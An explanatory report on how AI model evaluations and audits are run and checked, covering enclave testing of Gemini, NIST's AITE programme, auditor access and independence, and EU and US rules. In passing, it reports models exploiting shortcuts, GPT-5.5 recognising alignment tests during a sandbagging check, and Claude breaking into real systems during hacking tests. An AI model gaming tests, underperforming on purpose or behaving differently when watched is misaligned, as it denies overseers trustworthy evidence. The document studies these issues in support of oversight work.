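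OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the work. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, ran the first evaluation with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own unreleased prompts.

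The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Google DeepMind provides the model's weights, and the tester provides the prompts and the code for running the test.
2. Through PySyft, each side submits its material and approves what will run.
3. The job starts in an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to read. In such systems the hardware typically issues a signed record of the software it has loaded, and each side's material unlocks only if this record matches what they agreed to.
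4. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave.
5. The tester receives the results. Google sees neither the prompts nor the responses, and the tester never sees the weights.

OpenMined had tried something similar in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but that trial used only public material, namely the freely downloadable model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset. In the 2026 pilot, both sides had real secrets to protect. The two announcements give no scores and leave the findings to a technical report, so they are evidence that the procedure can work, not that it changes a model's score. They also don't describe the prompts as a test of reasoning, though the same procedure would suit one.

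"Mutually confidential" would be a more accurate name than "double-blind", because the pilot protected each side's secrets. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, which keeps their expectations from affecting the results. In this pilot, everyone knew which model was being tested and who was testing it, so a tester who wanted Gemini to do well could have chosen easy prompts or graded the answers generously. A test could also be blind in the medical sense if people graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

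The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud. The cryptographic checks are meant to spare testers from taking Google's word for what happens inside, but testers still have to trust the design of the hardware and security software, much of which comes from Google. Running the same test on a competitor's cloud would be more convincing. Google was also an early funder of OpenMined.

Flash-Lite is the small, cheap version of Gemini, so "frontier-class" is a generous description of the model too. ARC Prize lists the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 10.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with the same date, at 60.4%. A bigger model would need more hardware inside the enclave, and its weights would be more valuable to a thief. Testing agents would be harder still, because an agent that needs the internet could leak the questions.

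The method requires a lot of cooperation. OpenMined had worked on PySyft for nearly a decade, and the pilot involved Google's security, legal and engineering staff. A small evaluator could not arrange this alone, and a developer can refuse. According to Google's announcement, contracts and no-logging promises have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. These may be good enough for a routine benchmark. The enclave is more useful for government tests of cyberattack skills, whose questions are themselves sensitive, and for disputes like the one over Fable 5. With an enclave, ARC Prize could have tested the model without giving Anthropic the puzzles, though Anthropic would have had to do without the records it requires from everyone else.

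### NIST's blind data

A government can keep the test questions itself. On July 27, 2026, NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics, and video for public safety.

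Researchers and other experts can contribute original datasets and tasks, and in return NIST tests leading models on them and reports how the models compare. Developers can submit a model and find out how it performs across the whole collection. NIST plans four phases, starting with only a few outside models and tasks while it refines its methods and ending with continuous growth.

The exchange with data providers may be the programme's best feature. A genomics laboratory, for example, might have unpublished data and want to know which model handles it best, but lack the staff to run a proper comparison. NIST gets new questions from people who know the subject, without paying mathematicians or puzzle designers to invent them. The questions also come from real scientific work, which makes it easier to argue that the scores matter to other laboratories. Because the providers know the answers,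 NIST will need to make sure that no provider also works for a developer whose model is in the comparison.

AITE is voluntary, so a developer expecting a bad result can stay away. How well it protects the questions will depend on where the models run. The questions stay on NIST's computers if NIST runs the model there, but if it has to use a company's servers, it must send them the questions, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private set.

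NIST warns against reading much into the early scores. The programme starts with few datasets, so results may not predict performance elsewhere, and publishing a score does not mean the government approves the product. The three initial fields have little to do with reasoning in general. NIST intends to add language tasks and other kinds of AI later.

### New questions on a schedule

A tester can use questions briefly and then replace them, instead of guarding them for years. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) did this with problems from programming contests. It recorded each problem's date, so a tester could compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ended. Some of DeepSeek's models did much worse on the newer problems from one contest site, a sign that they had seen the older ones.

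Competitions for people are a convenient source of new questions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Epoch AI sees this as a model for other fields, because the judges had refined their methods over decades and could mark whole arguments as well as final answers. It suggests entering AI work for best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story contests. But the Olympiad has only six problems a year, far too few to distinguish between two good models.

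New tests can also take little work to make. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave AI models the assembly manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. People seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour, although the team did not measure this carefully. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make an interesting test of visual reasoning in about a week. A company choosing a model could make a similar test from its own manuals and replace it before the next purchase.

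The drawback is that scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. A drop from 80% to 70% could mean a worse model or harder questions. The standard solution is to run one unchanged model on both editions and apply the formula given earlier for ability and difficulty, log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* − *d*. Suppose that model gets 80% on the old edition and 70% on the new one. Its ability is the same, so the new questions must be harder by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.54. A newer model that gets 80% on the new edition would have got about 87% on the old one.

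This calculation is wrong if the unchanged model had memorised some of the old answers, which is often why the tester wanted new questions. If the unchanged model would have scored 75% on the old edition without memorisation, the new questions are only 0.25 harder, and the newer model's equivalent score is 84%. The tester can avoid the error by keeping some old questions secret and using only those to link the editions.

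A release schedule also has to keep up with improvements in the models. ARC Prize plans a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, so that older tasks matter less as they become exposed. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. About six months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score with OpenAI's own memory features. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in the first quarter of 2027, will test whether a system can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Changing the ability being tested may keep scores low for longer, but the results can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones.

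### Questions generated by rule

A computer with a rule for writing questions can renew a test at almost no cost. The multiplication test, Apple's templates and the Tower of Hanoi work this way, as do games that deal a new hand or build a new map every time. Epoch AI is particularly interested in long series of strategic card games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, because people get better at a game by playing it repeatedly and the evidence on whether AI can do the same is patchy.

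Generated questions prevent a model from memorising the test, but not from practising for it. A generator that produces 5,000 new questions for the tester can produce five million for a developer, each with its correct answer, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning. A developer that can work out the rule from a few examples doesn't need the original program. Nwadike and colleagues' worry about the 10,000th maths problem applies fully here, because the new questions are all of a familiar kind.

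Keeping the rule secret and changing it both help. In the study of invented languages, the questions were novel because people had designed the rules to conflict with ordinary language. Someone has to think of such rules, then check that each question can be solved and has only one reasonable answer. This is about as demanding as writing hidden questions by hand, but one good rule can supply thousands of questions.

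### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems from questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no known answers to leak. A program can check any proposed solution, for instance by confirming that a mathematical object has the required properties. When the solution is a proof, as it would be for the Riemann hypothesis, Lean can check it.

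A checked proof comes closer than any percentage score to ruling out explanations other than reasoning. The model can't have copied the whole argument if there was none to copy, and it can't have got a merely plausible argument past the checker. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. A careless translation could make a famous conjecture trivial. Programs that check other kinds of solution can also contain mistakes, and models that look for weaknesses in a grader may find them.

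Open problems make it much harder to compare models. Epoch AI concedes that they may not suit simple accuracy scores, and values each one more as a case study. Suppose two models attempt 20 open problems, and one solves three while the other solves two, including one that the first also solved. Of the three problems that only one model solved, the first model solved two, which is no better evidence that it is stronger than two heads in three tosses is evidence that a coin is biased. Problems also vary widely in difficulty, and nobody knows how hard an unsolved one is until someone solves it.

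Developers usually announce their successes rather than their failures, and they achieve them with different models, budgets and amounts of human help. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team cited two such successes in its 2026 results: OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Both are impressive, but they can't show which company's model reasons better. A fair comparison would require a list of problems chosen in advance, the same budget and instructions for every model, and a published record of the failures.

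The tester also has to retire each problem once its first solution is public, because later models may have been trained on it. The supply of suitable problems is limited, because each one has to be unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program.

Optimisation problems avoid some of these difficulties. AlgoTune measures how much faster models can make numerical programs run, and PostTrainBench measures how well they can train another model. Every entrant gets a numerical score, which makes comparison easy, and models can score higher than the best human. Epoch AI expects such problems to stay useful even if AI does all the work, since there will always be resources to save. Later models can still copy published solutions, but the tester can include the best one in the baseline and give credit only for improvements on it.

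## What independent evaluators have been able to check

Most readers can't repeat a test themselves, however carefully it was designed, so they have to trust whoever reports the score. Outside evaluators can help, but what they can conclude depends on the work they do, which ranges from rerunning a public benchmark to spending months inside a company.

### Re-running, verifying and auditing

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 90% on a physics exam and therefore reasons like an expert physicist. An evaluator can *re-run the test* to see whether the model again scores close to 90%, which takes only the questions and ordinary access to the model. To *verify the claim*, the evaluator has to decide whether the score and any other evidence justify saying the model reasons like an expert. This usually takes information from the developer, such as whether the exam was in the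 training data and how many versions of the model took it. An *auditor* checks the developer's systems and practices against a standard. If the standard required developers to report every version they tested, the auditor would check the records and interview staff to find out whether this developer did.

| Check | Question | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running a test | Does the score hold up? | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis, Vals AI, ARC Prize |
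| Verifying a claim | Does the evidence support what the developer says? | METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, mostly on safety |
| Auditing a company | Do its systems and practices meet a standard? | Nobody in full, though METR's 2026 work at Anthropic comes close |

Independent evaluators mostly re-run reasoning tests and reserve deeper checks for safety. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes this division. Apollo Research and METR carry out some safety evaluations in partnership with developers, while Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run open benchmarks after a model's release, though their scores are not the most often cited. The article proposes that outsiders check every benchmark score in a release announcement. It also suggests that companies give their private benchmarks to outside testers, who could run them on competitors' models.

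Official and academic plans follow the same pattern. UK AISI has listed misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems as its priorities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that assessors inside companies start with how a company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. A buyer could not use any of these assessments to judge whether a model reasons as well as its developer claims.

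Benchmark owners check reasoning scores, but so do evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, which mainly runs other people's tests. Safety assessors also use capability scores, as METR did at Anthropic. But re-running a test has limits that only inside information can overcome. Epoch AI's re-run of o3 on FrontierMath, for example, found a gap from OpenAI's reported score but did not explain it.

Safety should arguably come first, because a wrong safety claim could do far more damage than an inflated maths score, but the incentives to exaggerate are similar for both. In the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations. The same evaluation may be used as marketing, a governance tool and evidence for or against regulation.

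### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that took part in the sealed test of Gemini, led the most ambitious plan for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards, with deep, secure access to non-public information. Brundage directs AVERI, and the paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, so some of them work for organisations that might carry out the audits.

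Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much trust an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | Best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
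| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in the system | Near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Enough to examine all relevant systems and processes | The same, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Deep and continuous | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

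At each higher level, an auditor would see more of the model's internals, of how the company trains it and divides up its computing power, and of who makes which decisions. A few members of the audit team could read especially sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

If the developer with the physics score asked for an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might spend a few weeks giving the model new physics questions and reading the company's internal test reports. The auditor could then say that this version scores about 90% under stated conditions, but would still be taking the company's word that the original exam was never in the training data.

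At AAL-2, the auditor could search the training data for the exam and count how many versions of the model the company tested on it. If the company had tested 27 and published only the best result, the auditor would probably find out. An AAL-3 audit would also check for less direct ways the exam could have influenced the training data, such as through contractors who wrote practice problems or an older model that produced some of the training text. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out doctored records or a special model supplied for the test, and would keep checking as the product changed.

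AAL-2 would probably be enough for an advertising claim, because most ways of inflating a score leave traces in ordinary records. A government using a score to decide whether to restrict a model would have more reason to want protection against deception.

Even AAL-4 would not settle what "expert-level reasoning" means. It could establish that the company got its 90% honestly, but the score is still poor evidence if the test doesn't measure that kind of reasoning. Brundage and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they want auditors to protect the validity of the tests and choose their own measures instead of approving the company's. An auditor with that freedom could report that a physics exam does not support the claim. But the proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction, so it would cover a reasoning claim only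 indirectly, for instance if a model's unreliability harmed its users.

They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when its assumptions stop being true. This would suit reasoning scores well. For example, any audited score for Claude Fable 5 that included Opus 4.8's answers to flagged questions would have expired as soon as Anthropic changed its screening.

### What developers have offered

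Developers accept outside assessment in principle but describe it as an addition to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says a developer's internal teams typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities first and then the measures meant to contain them. Outsiders can support either stage by confirming the results, using independent methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks. The forum recommends this "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer, and its guidance covers only safety.

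OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is more useful for reasoning scores because it also covers capability tests and comparisons between models. OpenAI wants evaluators to name the claim they are testing and show how they looked for effects that could distort the result, such as shortcuts, refusals, contamination, broken questions and deliberate underperformance.

According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six after people reviewed the successful runs and disqualified those in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

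Apollo Research also tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. The test made clear to the model that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

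OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning since GPT-5. It also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own software for AI agents. This is a reasonable way to test what customers will use, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the harness, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a harness can change a score. The playbook does not cover who chooses the evaluator, who pays, or whether a developer can block publication.

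### METR at Anthropic

METR's 2026 work with Anthropic is an unusually detailed case of an outsider examining a developer's private information. It concerned the risk of catastrophic harm and the speed of AI research, so it is evidence about how outside checks work, not how well Claude reasons.

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions, and because METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

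Anthropic published another risk report in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of that report. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

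METR had much more information for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company for 11 weeks, between mid-August and late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

Independent evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

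Benchmark scores were central to this estimate. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, the index partly measures how hard each company worked on the tests. METR had trouble separating ability from tuning to the tests, even with weeks of inside access.

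METR's main dispute with Anthropic was about how the company described its progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If 1.97 is right, the public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two.

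Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### What the public was not allowed to see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It therefore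 included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee in Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 and declined to give the committee the full report. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

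Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the details, especially if publishing them would speed up a race it wants to slow down. But that doesn't explain why nobody else could check the evidence in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator could also read the redacted material and report only whether it supports METR's conclusions.

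Redaction did less damage to METR's report on GPT-5. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, says the report left out details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers could therefore follow most of the argument, whereas the Anthropic report requires them to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

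Preparing for an outside check can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing records of reasoning tests for an outsider might reveal similar oversights, such as failed runs that a company had forgotten to count.

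### The case for deeper access

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.
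- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than it does afterwards.

In May, Apollo Research (2026) had already argued that the recognition problem calls for *white-box* access, which lets evaluators study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it stands to gain from wider access, but its arguments do not depend on that interest.

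These reasons apply less strongly to reasoning scores. A published score usually describes a finished model, so it makes sense to test that model first. But the causes of an inflated score often lie in the training data or in a series of unpublished versions, and an evaluator brought in just before release sees neither. Access to the model's inner workings might also help evaluators determine whether it recalled an answer or worked it out, which they can't reliably tell from its written reasoning.

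In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access, and that OpenAI did not mention this promise when it announced the agreements.

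Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make such access useful. METR's experience shows why this is difficult. Its staff spent weeks inside Anthropic, but much of the redacted evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. An evaluator with full access may still lack data that could distinguish between two explanations. If the evaluator can't publish the data, the public gets an expert opinion it can't check.

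One remedy is to decide in advance what would count against a claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, and warns that embedded work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. For the physics claim, the developer might say that its model does equally well on new problems, and agree beforehand that a drop of more than five points would refute this. The evaluator would then need a particular model and a set of unpublished questions, which is much less access than working inside the company with general permission to inspect what it does.

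### Conditions for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI systems, founded and chairs. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
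2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
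4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a result.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

METR's report on Anthropic met some of these conditions better than others. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The redactions fit the letter less well. Protecting research secrets from competitors probably counts as protecting intellectual property, but White's reply gives no date for ending the redactions.

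According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum had published a fuller standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who had criticised the forum's ties to the AI industry, examined AEF-1 after people involved in the project pointed him to it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he concludes that the 19-page document is full of loopholes.

The clearest loophole is in the AEF-1 checklist question on whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, and that METR still recorded "No". He links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks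 even though the checklist didn't require it.

AEF-1 also has a general requirement that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This surely covers a job offer from the company, but the checklist doesn't mention such offers, so the standard relies on evaluators to recognise the conflict. Scientific journals avoid this problem by asking directly. The journal PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

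Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not bar that company's competitors from doing so. Goodfire, for instance, is to assess OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The forum's September letter is stricter. It rules out ownership or governance by any leading AI company, though a small investment might not count as ownership.

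He also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general disclosure requirement might cover a donor's shares, but only if the evaluator knows about them and considers them relevant. Explicitly asking donors about their stakes would be a simple improvement.

Fear of losing access is harder to deal with. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and he is largely right, because a standard for evaluators can't oblige a company to keep admitting them. The September letter asks companies not to retaliate, but its examples are lawsuits and loss of funding, not loss of access. Long contracts that a company can't cancel over an unwelcome finding would reduce this fear, as would a legal right of access, which only a government could grant.

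Bak-Coleman's cases are evidence of ties between evaluators and AI companies, but they don't show that a tie changed a finding, so he goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". METR told the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and that the company had redacted most of the best evidence, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to do. Still, readers can't see criticisms an evaluator left out, so it is reasonable to want stricter rules even before anyone finds a clear case of bias.

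The same conflicts arise with reasoning scores. ARC Prize tests models from some of its own sponsors, and OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath. The heads of Artificial Analysis and Vals AI signed the September letter in a personal capacity, but the letter was written for evaluators who work inside companies. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 25 earlier works, recommends a simpler step that benchmark testers could take immediately, which is to describe in every evaluation report who the auditor is, the evaluation's scope and methods, the auditor's resources and access, how the process stayed sound, and who reviewed it. Most of this would fit in a paragraph beside a score.

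### Staff and money

There are too few independent evaluators to carry out the plans that others have proposed. METR's team at Anthropic spent about half a person-year (2.5 people for 11 weeks), mainly on one question. GovAI recommends continuous assessments in at least three areas, with detailed reports at least every quarter. If each area needed as many people as METR's question did, covering five companies would take about 38 full-time assessors (2.5 × 3 × 5). They would need enough expertise to work at the companies they were assessing, which can usually pay more. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in the number of auditors among the conditions for their plan to succeed.

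In a 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, warned that evaluators already face significant limits on access and that stricter security will make access harder to get. Sealed computation like that in the Gemini pilot could help with tests, but not with interviews or reading a company's records.

Every source of funding for evaluators has drawbacks. An evaluator that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them. Philanthropic grants avoid this problem, but Bak-Coleman objects that they may come from people who own shares in AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan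 to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* uses as its model the German TÜV organisations, which grew out of steam boiler inspection. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that several funders could share the cost so that no evaluator depends on just one.

Getting access to a company to find out what it trained a model on and how many versions it tested costs more than re-running a reasoning benchmark. Safety assessors embedded in the company will already have signed the confidentiality agreements and passed the security checks, and will know whom to ask. Adding those two questions to their work would cost much less than a separate audit, provided the company lets them publish the answers.

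## What laws and official programmes require, and who would oversee the evaluators

An evaluator needs a company's permission to search its training data or count its unpublished model versions. A law could require the company to give that permission. But officials in the European Union and the United States wrote their rules on AI testing mainly to prevent serious harm, and none of these rules sets a standard for measuring reasoning.

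| Rule | What it covers | Who does the measuring | Who checks | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) | Abilities and risks of the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer, plus outside evaluators if it has signed the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can demand changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines |
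| US executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) | Hacking and other cyber skills | Federal agencies | The same agencies | Early government access, but no power to block release |
| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Each company's safety controls | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Catastrophic risks | The developer | The state's attorney general | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules, but not for the result itself |

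### How Europe classifies models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning that they are powerful or widespread enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, as judged by suitable methods that include benchmarks. The article also allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to designate a model using criteria in Annex XIII.

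The Act contains a shortcut too. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of calculations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters would cross the line after about 8.3 trillion tokens. A developer can work this out before the model has answered a single question, and can't lower the figure by making the model do badly on a test. The drawback is that the figure measures what went into the model and not what it can do. In Kearns's thesis, a model's size alone predicted its score on a hidden task much less accurately than its scores on other tests did.

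Annex XIII lists several other criteria, such as the number of business users, the training data and benchmark results. When assessing a model's abilities, the Commission should consider how well the model adapts to new and distinct tasks, how independently it can act and which tools it can use. Adapting to new tasks is close to what ARC Prize tries to test, so this criterion is the closest any of these rules comes to addressing reasoning. The annex names no benchmark and sets no pass mark, but the Commission can add benchmarks later.

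A pass mark would be hard to set. Suppose a model counted as high-impact if it scored at least 80% on GPQA Diamond. A model that could answer 77% of all such questions would reach 80% about one time in six, depending on which 198 questions were on the test. If the same threshold applied to ARC-AGI-3, whether a model passed could depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% at maximum effort, depending on the harness used. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

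The Commission's own scientists have given it reasons for caution. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson and colleagues at its Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks. They found contaminated data, poor documentation, doubtful construct validity, gaming of results and commercial pressure to produce record scores. They also criticised testing a model once and in isolation, when people use it together with other software. Bean and colleagues found much the same faults in the benchmarks themselves.

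If a model crosses the computing threshold, its developer can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Low benchmark scores would support that argument, so the Commission would need to watch for low-effort testing.

A developer whose model has systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when an early search finds nobody qualified. Because so few evaluators are available, companies could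 use the second exception often. They would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined when it came out, but the duties in the Act apply either way. The Act gives the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The Commission can then evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a serious deterrent to hiding a dangerous ability, but they mostly don't cover an inflated reasoning score in an advertisement.

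### The American order and its 30-day window

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

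As with any hidden benchmark, outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, though the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

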